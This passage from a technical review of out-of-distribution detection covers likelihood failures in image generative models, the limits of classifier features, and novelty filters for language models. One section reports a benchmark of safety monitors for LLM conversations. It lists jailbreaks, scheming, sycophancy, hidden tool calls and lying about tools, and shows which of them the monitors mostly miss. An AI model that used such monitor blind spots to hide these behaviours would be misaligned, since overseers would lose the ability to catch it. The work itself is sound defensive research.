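The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how spread out the novel inputs are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q,p)$ is the average of $\log (q/p)$ over draws from $Q$, where $q$ is the density of $Q$. It is zero if the model fits the novel inputs perfectly and positive otherwise.

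Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use this identity to explain the high likelihoods. For a perfect model of the inliers, the average log-likelihood of inliers is $-H(P)$. Novel inputs therefore get higher likelihoods on average whenever

$$H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) < H(P).$$

Suppose each of 3,072 coordinates follows $N(0,1)$ for inliers and $N(0, 0.1^2)$ for novel inputs, and the model matches the inlier distribution exactly. The model fits the novel inputs badly, with a KL divergence of 1.808 nats per coordinate, but their entropy is 2.303 nats per coordinate lower than the inliers'. Their expected log-likelihood under the model is therefore higher by 0.495 nats per coordinate, or about 1,520 nats in total.

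Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show when a gap between the average log-likelihoods is likely to hold for individual inputs. If $\mu > 0$ is the gap and $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods, Chebyshev's inequality implies that a novel input has a higher likelihood than an inlier with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. Here $\sigma^2$ is about 1,536, so the probability is above 99.9%. A test for low likelihood would have an AUROC below 0.001, even though squared length separates the two groups completely (about 31 for novel inputs and 3,072 for inliers).

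The entropy of real images is unknown, but it can't be higher than a model's average negative log-likelihood on them. Nalisnick and colleagues report that a Glow trained on house numbers averages 2.057 bits per pixel value on house-number images, while the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averages 2.389 on the same images. The CIFAR-10 model's divergence from the house-number distribution is therefore at least 0.332 bits per value, or about 700 nats per image. It fits house numbers far worse than the model trained on them, yet it still gives them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs.

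The identity holds for both good and bad models, so it doesn't show whether a perfect model's divergence would be larger. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that if photographs and house numbers had disjoint supports, a perfect model would have an infinite divergence and give house numbers an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. They conclude that poor fit may be part of the problem.

### Simple images

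Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested how likelihood depends on the complexity of an image. They started with random noise, averaged it over blocks of pixels, and enlarged the result to the original size. Larger blocks give simpler images, and the largest block gives a single colour. The log-likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the blocks grew, even though none of these images looks like a photograph.

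They then measured complexity by the size of an image after lossless compression. Across twelve datasets, its correlation with log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Their corrected novelty score subtracts the compressed size from the model's cost, both in bits per pixel value:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

As explained earlier, a compressor implicitly assigns probabilities to images, so this is a likelihood ratio. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the novel inputs cancels in the average of any such ratio, which leaves only the difference between the two models' divergences. These are the AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10:

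| Images compared with the training photographs | Low likelihood | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The last row should be 0.5 because its photographs are inliers. Serrà and colleagues used training images as the inliers, so part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 comes from the difference between images the model has and hasn't seen. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the corrected score for CIFAR-100 was 0.535, barely better than chance.

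The correction can also make detection worse when the novel images are more complex than the inliers. A later comparison used a different flow model, with handwritten digits as inliers and clothing as novel images. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.979, while a complexity-based score had an AUROC of 0.341.

Contrast also affects likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found that moving pixel values towards middle grey, which lowers contrast, raised the likelihood of both photographs and images of house numbers. The pixel values in house-number images have about the same average as those in CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, like the narrow Gaussian inside the wide one.

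A related explanation is that unfamiliar images may have low local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which images can vary near a given image. Kamkari and colleagues (2024) proposed using this dimension to correct likelihoods. Suppose a model lets images vary by about 1 unit in some directions and only 0.01 in others. Narrowing one direction from 1 unit to 0.01 multiplies the peak density by 100, which adds 4.6 nats to the log density. A region with 200 more narrow directions can therefore have a log density 920 nats higher and still contain almost no probability. Varying in fewer directions is one way for images to have low entropy, so this explanation is compatible with the entropy argument.

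### What the models learn

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) attribute the high likelihoods to the model. They find that normalizing flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of turning images into noise, neither of which is specific to the training images.

The design of a flow such as Glow may explain why it gives unfamiliar images high likelihood. Each coupling layer leaves half of its input values unchanged and uses a network to shift and rescale the other half based on the unchanged values. The likelihood rises when the network can accurately predict one half from the other. In a smooth image, a pixel's value is easy to predict from nearby pixels, whatever the image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues changed the coupling layers to favour the content of the training images, and detection improved.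 They also found that properties that help a flow generate realistic images can make it worse at detection.

The volume term in a flow's likelihood can't be the only cause. In Glow, that term is what raises the likelihood of house numbers, but house numbers still had higher likelihoods when Nalisnick and colleagues used a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models didn't help either.

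For the constant-volume version, they approximated the gap by assuming that both datasets have the same mean. The average log-likelihood of house numbers minus that of photographs is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_z^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

The three numbers are the differences in pixel variance between the datasets in each colour channel, $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of the flow's noise distribution, and the $\alpha$'s depend on the flow's parameters. The result can't be negative, whatever the parameters are. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, but if it is right, the failure is built into this family of models, so we can't use these models to tell whether the true density has the same problem.

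The argument applies to any noise distribution whose log density is concave, which includes the Gaussian but not a mixture of well-separated Gaussians. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) tried a mixture because real datasets may form several clusters. The mixture lowered the likelihoods of handwritten digits under models trained on clothing, and of house numbers under models trained on CIFAR-10.

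### A tiny error is enough

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods to errors in the models. Any such error must be small, since Glow never generates a house number, but they show that a small error is enough to cause the high likelihoods.

In their example, the inliers are a million equally likely images, and there are 100 novel images. If a model wrongly assigns one ten-thousandth of the total probability to the novel images, each has probability $10^{-6}$, slightly more than any inlier. The average log-likelihood of the inliers falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. With fewer novel images, a smaller error is enough to make each one more likely than an inlier. Zhang and colleagues expect smooth images to be much less varied than textured ones, so low entropy is part of their explanation too.

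For real images, the error can be almost unimaginably small. Suppose a model generates photographs perfectly, except that once in $10^{300}$ draws it uses the Glow trained on house numbers. Its cost for house numbers is at most

$$2.057 + \frac{\log_2 10^{300}}{3{,}072} \approx 2.38 \text{ bits per pixel value},$$

about the same as the 2.389 of the real Glow trained on CIFAR-10. No feasible number of samples would reveal the flaw, and the likelihood of held-out photographs would hardly change.

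The same calculation weakens the case for disjoint supports. If one real photograph in $10^{300}$ came from the distribution of house numbers, the true density would also give house numbers a negative log-likelihood of no more than 2.38 bits. A perfect model would then assign them higher likelihood than photographs, provided the entropy of photographs is above 2.38 bits. Zhang and colleagues assume that the true share is zero, but no dataset can rule out a share this small.

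#### Their case against the typical set

Zhang and colleagues also question flagging everything outside the typical set. For sequences of 100 independent digits, each 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, the typical set contains sequences with about 75 ones. The sequence with 100 ones lies outside it, even though it is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher probability, so small size and high probability don't single out the typical set.

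Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that what counts as typical depends on the quantity measured. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the origin has an extremely unusual length but an ordinary average coordinate, while a vector of 3,072 ones has an ordinary length but an average coordinate 55 standard deviations from zero.

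These objections show that typicality doesn't define novelty, but a typicality test can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such tests work by correcting the models' errors. If a model wrongly gives some unfamiliar images very high likelihoods, a test that flags very high likelihoods will catch them. Wang and colleagues instead take the success of their white-noise test as a sign that the model may be sound even when a likelihood test fails. The tests would work under either explanation, so their success doesn't favour one over the other.

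### Experiments that change the entropy

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tried to reverse the failure by adding noise to images. In their first experiment, they added Gaussian noise to images of house numbers but not to the inliers. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, the AUROC rose to nearly 1 once the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than three of the usual 256 brightness levels.

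They attribute this to entropy, which always rises when noise is added. But the noise can also change the divergence, because the training images are clean. The experiment measures the sum of both effects, so it can't show that entropy alone is responsible.

A real detector doesn't know which images to perturb. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, therefore compares each image with the training images, using the features of a separate network pretrained on ImageNet. It adds more noise to less similar images and then computes the flow's likelihood. They also tried giving the flow only the noise, without the image, and using the similarity alone as the score. These are AUROCs with ResFlow, another type of normalising flow:

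| Inliers | Novel images | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Similarity alone did at least as well as SPEM on nine of the ten pairs Kim and Yoon tested, so the pretrained network probably accounts for most of SPEM's performance. They don't claim that SPEM beats similarity alone. To show that the flow can contribute, they replaced the similarities with random numbers that were only moderately informative. With house numbers as inliers and CIFAR-10 as novel images, SPEM raised the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.816. But the flow's ordinary likelihood already achieves 0.997 on that pair, so adding the random numbers made detection much worse.

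The noise-only results show that a flow's likelihood can vary with the strength of the noise in an image that contains nothing else. This agrees with Serrà and colleagues' experiment on blocks of noise, but the true density could vary in the same way.

The Fashion-MNIST row is more informative about the cause. Glow gave handwritten digits higher likelihoods than clothing, but ResFlow usually gave clothing the higher likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.880. The entropy of the digits doesn't depend on the choice of flow, so it can't alone explain why the two results differ. The architecture may not be the only reason either, because Kim and Yoon enlarged the images and copied them into three colour channels.

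### When a better density model detects worse

A better density model doesn't always detect novelty better, as Zhang and colleagues found with a smaller Glow. Li and colleagues give a simpler example. Inliers follow $N(0,1)$, novel inputs follow $N(2,1)$, and the model is $N(\mu,1)$. The correct model has $\mu = 0$ and an AUROC of 0.855. As $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the inliers arbitrarily badly, but its AUROC rises towards 0.921 because it increasingly flags only large values as novel.

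They found a similar conflict in the model behind the Mahalanobis score, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the features of an ImageNet classifier, with one component per class. Gradually replacing the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix lowered the likelihood of held-out inliers, but each step improved detection of images from unfamiliar categories. However, every model in this series assumes Gaussian classes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen as a model approaches the true density.

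Their results for image models are less regular. They trained flows of several sizes on celebrity portraits and used CIFAR-10 as the novel images. The flows that assigned the lowest likelihoods to held-out portraits were poor at detecting the novel images. As the fit improved, detection first improved and then got worse.

Li and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, trained on ImageNet. They used its diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood, as the novelty score. The score failed badly at detecting photographs of textures but did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. The model could often restore noisy texture images accurately without having trained on the texture collection, which suggests that flows aren't the only models that learn general image structure. Because the experiment used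 a single model, it doesn't show whether a worse generator would be a better detector.

Another of their examples shows why a perfect density may be the wrong score even for familiar inputs. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in the training data, but the dogs belong to 1,000 equally common breeds and the cats to ten, so each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns these frequencies exactly will rate every dog as more novel than any cat, although neither is novel.

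### What would settle the question

Most of these explanations are compatible. Simple images have low entropy, a low intrinsic dimension is one form of simplicity, and a flow that learns local structure will fit many simple images fairly well. When entropy is low, even a tiny estimation error can produce a high likelihood. The main disagreement is about the true density at the novel images.

If that density is high, models with different architectures should keep ranking house numbers above photographs as they become more accurate. If it is zero, they should stop once they are accurate enough. Current models don't follow either pattern clearly. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the ranking never reversed during Glow's training, which is consistent with a high true density. Yet changing the coupling layers or the noise distribution can change the result, and Zhang and colleagues' PixelCNN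 learned to give digits low likelihoods with little loss on clothing. Evidently, models trained on the same data can assign quite different likelihoods to unfamiliar images.

Data with a known density would provide a cleaner test. One source is a trained Glow model, which Zhang and colleagues treated as the true distribution. Its density is exact for its own samples and still high for house numbers, which proves that a perfect density can fail on image-like data. But this artificial distribution includes Glow's errors, so the result can't show whether real photographs behave the same way.

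A better source would be a program that draws scenes with known probabilities and adds a known amount of noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a novel image differs from every scene the program can draw by at least 0.1 in each of 3,072 pixel values. These differences lower the image's true log density by at least 150,000 nats, whereas the noise in an ordinary inlier lowers its log density by only about 1,500 nats. If a model trained on the program's images gave the novel image a high likelihood, the cause would have to be estimation error.

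This experiment could show how badly current models err outside their training data, but it couldn't determine the true density of photographs at images of house numbers. That density may depend on an event as rare as one in $10^{300}$, which no collection of photographs can measure. A higher likelihood on held-out photographs therefore doesn't guarantee that a density test will reject house numbers. Anyone who wants it to do so has to build that requirement into the model or the score.

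## Whether a network's features can reveal novel inputs

Testing a classifier's features avoids estimating a density over pixels, but a network trained only to separate its classes may discard the information that distinguishes novel inputs from the training data.

Li and colleagues argue that classifiers trained only on inliers are the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar classes. They trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. In another experiment, a ResNet trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy on those classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected dogs as novel with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

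Suppose that dogs, a novel class, had exactly the same distribution of features as cats, one of three equally common known classes. Any test based on the features would then flag the same share of dogs as of cats, however good its score or calibration. Flagging every dog would mean flagging every cat, and cats are a third of the inliers. A test with a false alarm rate of 5% could therefore flag at most 15% of cats, and so at most 15% of dogs.

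### Missing information or a poor score

A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the score doesn't use it. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes in two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The novel images were textures, plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from the larger ImageNet-21K collection that show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

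For each network and novel set, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both inliers and novel images, then tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector doesn't have the novel images in advance. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the harder sets from the inliers. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 an irreducible error that no feature-based method can avoid.

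That claim is too strong, because the oracle is linear. In the earlier example where inliers follow $N(0,1)$ and novel inputs cluster tightly around zero, a linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, but flagging values close to zero gives 0.94. The oracle also uses only the last layer of features. In the object detector tested with PLUM, an earlier, general-purpose layer revealed unknown objects far better than a late one.

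The oracle's AUROC can also make features look better than they are. Suppose a novel class has the same features as one of 1,000 equally common known classes. A classifier that flags every input with those features as novel has an AUROC of 0.9995, even though it can't tell the two classes apart.

#### Features that only add noise

The Mahalanobis score did worse than the oracle, and much of the difference came from features irrelevant to the novel set. Suppose a network has 2,048 independent, standardised features, and novel inputs shift one of them by three standard deviations. This raises the average squared distance by 9, but the squared distance has a standard deviation of 64 among inliers, so the AUROC is only about 0.54. Using only 32 features, including the shifted one, would raise it to about 0.76, and using the shifted feature alone would raise it to 0.97.

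Li and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to the features of inliers and novel images together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

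A detector's builder can't choose these components without the novel images, and components chosen for one set of images may be wrong for another. For the smaller vision transformer, the 32 components chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of textures and iNaturalist images much worse. Two existing methods, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only inliers. On ImageNet-OOD, they helped the ResNets but gave the vision transformers little or no improvement over the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

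### Attempts to repair the classifier

Larger networks trained on more data keep more information. These are the shares of novel images that Li and colleagues' networks missed when the novelty score was low confidence and the threshold accepted 95% of inliers:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 71% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% |
| ViT-L/14, pretrained with CLIP | 69% | 54% |
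| ViT-G/14, pretrained with DINOv2 | 56% | 48% |

The last network learned its features from internet-scale data without labels. Its oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points below perfect, and the best practical score was well below the oracle's.

Another weakness of confidence is that it measures doubt about the label, which can be high even for an inlier. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so an uncertain prediction is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as inliers, the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD was around 0.6.

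Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain on sample outliers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with outliers from a version of TinyImageNet, it improved detection of most unfamiliar classes but not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in changed conditions, such as blurred photographs or pictures from another collection. The training had made the network uncertain about inputs that it could otherwise have classified.

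Training a network with an extra class for "everything else" is equally sensitive to the choice of examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It detected bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Li and colleagues are less convincing in their case against ensembles and Bayesian methods, which look for inputs on which plausible versions of a network disagree. They object that more inliers leave less uncertainty about the network's parameters, so with unlimited data the disagreement would vanish even on novel inputs. In their experiment, detection did get worse as the training set grew. But they fixed the features and estimated uncertainty only in a final linear layer, which enough inliers can determine completely. Separately trained networks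 can agree on every inlier and still disagree on other inputs. In the earlier experiments that combined p-values from several pretrained networks, some novel images stood out in only one network.

### The case for using features anyway

Many novel inputs differ obviously from the training data, and MaSF's results showed that features often reveal them. Li and colleagues also found that adding the Mahalanobis and confidence scores helped several networks detect textures. But features were less useful in difficult cases. MaSF was worse than plain confidence at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and the combined score had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

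A classifier can fail to detect even obvious differences. Li and colleagues found that every confidence-based score they tried was close to chance on a class of striped patterns from the texture collection, although these patterns look nothing like most ImageNet photographs.

Another defence is broader pretraining, which teaches a network distinctions that its final task doesn't require. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that detection generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet. Among the most accurate networks, the pretraining data mattered more, and those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD. However, ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on pictures like the "novel" ones. Their success is evidence for pretraining on the kinds of input a detector will face, but weaker evidence that pretraining helps with kinds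 missing from the pretraining data.

Another objection is that the test is too strict. Users mostly care about inputs that the model handles badly, and Li and colleagues agree that a model should often cope with a noisy image or a scan from another hospital instead of flagging it. They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its confidence scores failed to flag at least 95% of examples from a collection based on image captions, no better than a random score. These examples have the same three possible answers as the training data, so whether this failure matters depends on how accurately the model judges them.

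This objection justifies missing changes of style, but not missing the dogs labelled as trucks. It also changes the null hypothesis from "the input comes from the training distribution" to "the model is accurate on this input". The earlier comparison of fourteen uncertainty methods showed that a good test of one hypothesis can be a poor test of the other.

### Choosing a reference set for a language model

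A large language model's training distribution may be unclear. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that the data are very broad and often proprietary, and that training has several phases with different data. People who build detectors therefore usually choose a reference set and test whether an input resembles it.

What counts as novel depends on which inputs are chosen as the reference set. A recipe request is novel for a system that summarises news, but not for a general assistant. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) uses the requests that one specialised agent should handle. Others use safe conversations, so that novelty signals possible harm.

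#### Averages that hide the evidence

A language model produces one feature vector per token, and detectors often average these vectors before computing a Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues show how averaging can hide novelty. In their toy example, every inlier has one token vector near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, while every novel text has token vectors near $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both kinds of text have an average near $(0,0)$.

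Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with one that gives more weight to tokens pointing in a learned direction. For token vectors $z_1,\dots,z_S$, a direction $w$ and a constant $\beta \ge 0$, it computes

$$a_w = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_s}}{\sum_{t=1}^{S} e^{\beta w^\top z_t}}\; w^\top z_s.$$

The score is the sum, over many directions, of the squared difference between $a_w$ and the same quantity computed from all the training tokens together. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens have equal weight and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. In the toy example, with $w = (1,1)$ and $\beta = 1$, an inlier has $a_w \approx 1.93$ and a novel text has $a_w \approx 0$. AP-OOD needs only inliers to learn its directions, but it can also use outliers.

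Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model trained to summarise BBC news. The novel texts were Reddit posts, casual dialogues and articles from other news outlets. Using the features of the input text, AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.884 for the Mahalanobis distance. With thresholds that accept 95% of inliers, AP-OOD missed 4.7% of novel texts and the Mahalanobis distance missed 39.7%. The difference was largest for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, of which AP-OOD missed 12.9% and the Mahalanobis distance missed 92.2%.

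Hofmann and colleagues also tested perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds each token on average. Its average AUROC was only 0.638 on the generated summaries, and it did worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. It came closer to AP-OOD in English-to-French translation, with an average AUROC of 0.723 compared with 0.774 for AP-OOD on the output features. They attribute this to the number of good outputs each task allows. A sentence has few good translations, so an improbable output suggests that something is wrong, whereas an article has many good summaries and each of them can be fairly improbable. Translation was difficult for every method, and AP-OOD missed 70.4% of the novel texts.

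#### Treating unusual prompts as unsafe

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, propose T3, a filter that learns only from safe prompts. Its reference set has about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of instructions for assistants. Three embedding models turn each prompt into a vector, and T3 measures the vector's position relative to its neighbours.

For each embedding model, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to contain its $k$ nearest reference prompts. It records whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to contain its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other test prompts, and records whether any reference prompts fall inside, and how many. T3 fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to these twelve numbers for safe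 prompts, and uses the fitted model to compute a new prompt's novelty score.

The following results are for the support vector machine. The false alarm rate is the share of safe prompts flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful texts. The last two columns describe the competing detector with the highest AUROC.

| Harmful texts | T3: AUROC | T3: false alarms | Best competitor: AUROC | Best competitor: false alarms |
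|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.921 | 51.7% |
| Davidson | 0.991 | 3.5% | 0.979 | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments | 0.968 | 17.2% | 0.971 | 14.1% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.891 | 82.7% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.853 | 80.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.842 | 78.1% |

Ganguly and colleagues give false alarm rates for the "best baseline" of 75.2% on OffensEval and 61.7% on Davidson. In their own results, Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, had considerably lower rates on both.

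Differences in format may explain part of T3's success. OffensEval and Davidson consist of tweets, whereas the safe texts in the comparison are instructions to an assistant, so a detector could do well by recognising tweets. T3 did badly on BeaverTails and XSTest, which contain questions phrased much like ordinary requests. A prompt's score also depends on the other prompts in the test batch, so similar harmful texts could be easier to detect in a batch than alone.

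T3's AUROC for toxic prompts stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 across fourteen languages, although its reference set was English. The results in other languages raise the same concern, because a detector that flagged all Japanese text would also separate toxic Japanese from safe English.

#### Monitors for unfamiliar failures

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) included the reference set in their benchmark, MOOD. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on a set of about 85,000 conversations that deliberately excluded seven kinds of failure. The underlying language models' pretraining may have included these behaviours, but the guard models' safety training didn't.

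They then added two novelty scores to the guard model's score. One is the perplexity of a conversation under a model trained on safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's features at the last token. They chose the weight of the novelty score without using the unfamiliar failures. Every threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. These are the shares of unsafe conversations caught with Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters:

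| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Hiding tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
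| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages (38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both scores) because they include a set of familiar unsafe conversations. The improvement is about the same size with or without that set.

Perplexity helped most when many tokens were unusual, as in sycophantic replies full of flattery. If flattery adds 1 nat of surprise to each of 200 tokens in a 400-token conversation, the average rises by 0.5 nats. If a false claim about a tool adds 3 nats to each of ten tokens, the average rises by only 0.075 nats, so a detector that averages over the conversation can easily miss it.

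To understand the Mahalanobis score, Feng and colleagues plotted the features of a larger guard model. The familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay near that line, and for these the score added relatively little to the guard model. Insecure code and deception about tools lay further away, and the relative improvements were larger. But the guard model alone detected almost none of these failures, and even with the largest improvement, more than nine in ten went undetected.

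Features from the guard model, which was fine-tuned for safety, worked better for this purpose than those of the original pretrained model. The Mahalanobis score raised the average to 38.1% with the guard model's features, but only to 32.1% with the original model's. The advantage appeared mainly at the last token, where the guard model produces its safety judgement. This is some evidence that training for a task doesn't always discard the information a detector needs, at least when the task is close to the detector's purpose.

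An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one, at 29.5%, because their outputs were highly correlated. Larger models did not always do better. Among the Qwen2.5 models, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both novelty scores caught 29.9%, while one with 32 billion parameters and no novelty score caught 28.5%. For Gemma 2, the combined detector's average fell from 39.2% at nine billion parameters to 33.3% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect the largest model needed different training settings.

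More varied safety training also didn't reliably improve detection. For the smallest Gemma model, training one guard on six kinds of failure raised detection of the seventh, scheming, to 70.2%, while six separate guards, each trained on one extra kind, together caught 36.1%. For jailbreaks and sycophancy, the single guard did no better than the six separate ones.

The Mahalanobis score also caused many false alarms on harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised this to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis score raised it to 98.4%. Including 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the reference set lowered the 98.4% to 7.6%, with no loss of detection on the original test sets. This doesn't show whether harmful Swahili conversations would still be flagged,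 since the added examples make the language itself familiar.

### Evidence that a feature space is adequate

Whether a network's features can reveal novel inputs depends on the use, because no set of features suits every novel distribution. The detector's builder first has to say which novel inputs matter and which changes the detector should ignore. A hospital might want to detect unfamiliar diseases but accept scans from a new machine.

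An oracle like Li and colleagues' can then test whether the features contain the information needed to separate novel inputs from known ones, preferably using a flexible classifier as well as a linear one. If neither classifier works on the features but one works on the raw inputs or another network's features, the features have lost useful information. If an oracle works but the detector doesn't, the problem is the detector's score. AUROC can be high even when novel inputs completely overlap with one known class, so the comparison should also test each novel class against the known classes it most resembles.

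Shaheen and Mendelson represent a request by the most active of about 16,000 interpretable features in each layer of a language model, and flag requests whose features change from layer to layer in unusual ways. The method worked reasonably well on broad topics, but detection with the smaller model tested was much worse on CLINC150, which covers 150 specific user intentions. They suspect that the features were too coarse, so that different intentions activated many of the same ones. An oracle trained on those features could test that explanation.

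A successful oracle shows only that detection is possible once someone knows what to look for. The detector itself needs to be tested, at the false alarm rate planned for use, on kinds of novel input that were not used to choose its layer, components or weights. It also needs to be tested on harmless controls that share the superficial properties of the novel inputs, such as ordinary tweets for a filter tested on abusive ones, or safe Swahili conversations for a monitor of unsafe conversations.

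If a detector catches all of 300 independently drawn examples of one kind of novel input, its miss rate for that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. Another 300 examples of the same kind would tighten that bound, but they would not measure how often the detector misses other kinds.

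## What a controlled false alarm rate is worth in use

A builder can guarantee a false alarm rate without knowing anything about the novel inputs to come. Hennhöfer and colleagues argue that this answers the basic question of how often a threshold will flag normal inputs by mistake, and that too many false alarms waste investigators' time and make them stop trusting the system. But the guarantee can hold even when most flags are wrong, and it covers only inliers like those in the calibration set.

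### How many flags are right

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, and that a test has a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90%. It flags 90 of the novel inputs and 495 of the 9,900 inliers. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged inputs are novel, even though the false alarm rate is 5%, as guaranteed.

If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are novel, $\alpha$ the false alarm rate and $\beta$ the power, the share of flags that are right is roughly

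$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Calibration fixes only the false alarm rate $\alpha$. A stricter level reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the power $\beta$, the share of novel inputs that the test detects. For example, if inliers' scores follow $N(0,1)$ and novel inputs' scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean 2.93 higher, the test has a power of 90% at the 5% level but 43% at the 0.1% level.

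| Novel inputs among 10,000 | Flags that are right at the 5% level | Flags that are right at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67% | 98% |
| 100 | 15% | 81% |
| 10 | 2% | 30% |

Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. The 495 false alarms may not matter if the system just takes a second photograph, but they probably do if a doctor has to review each case.

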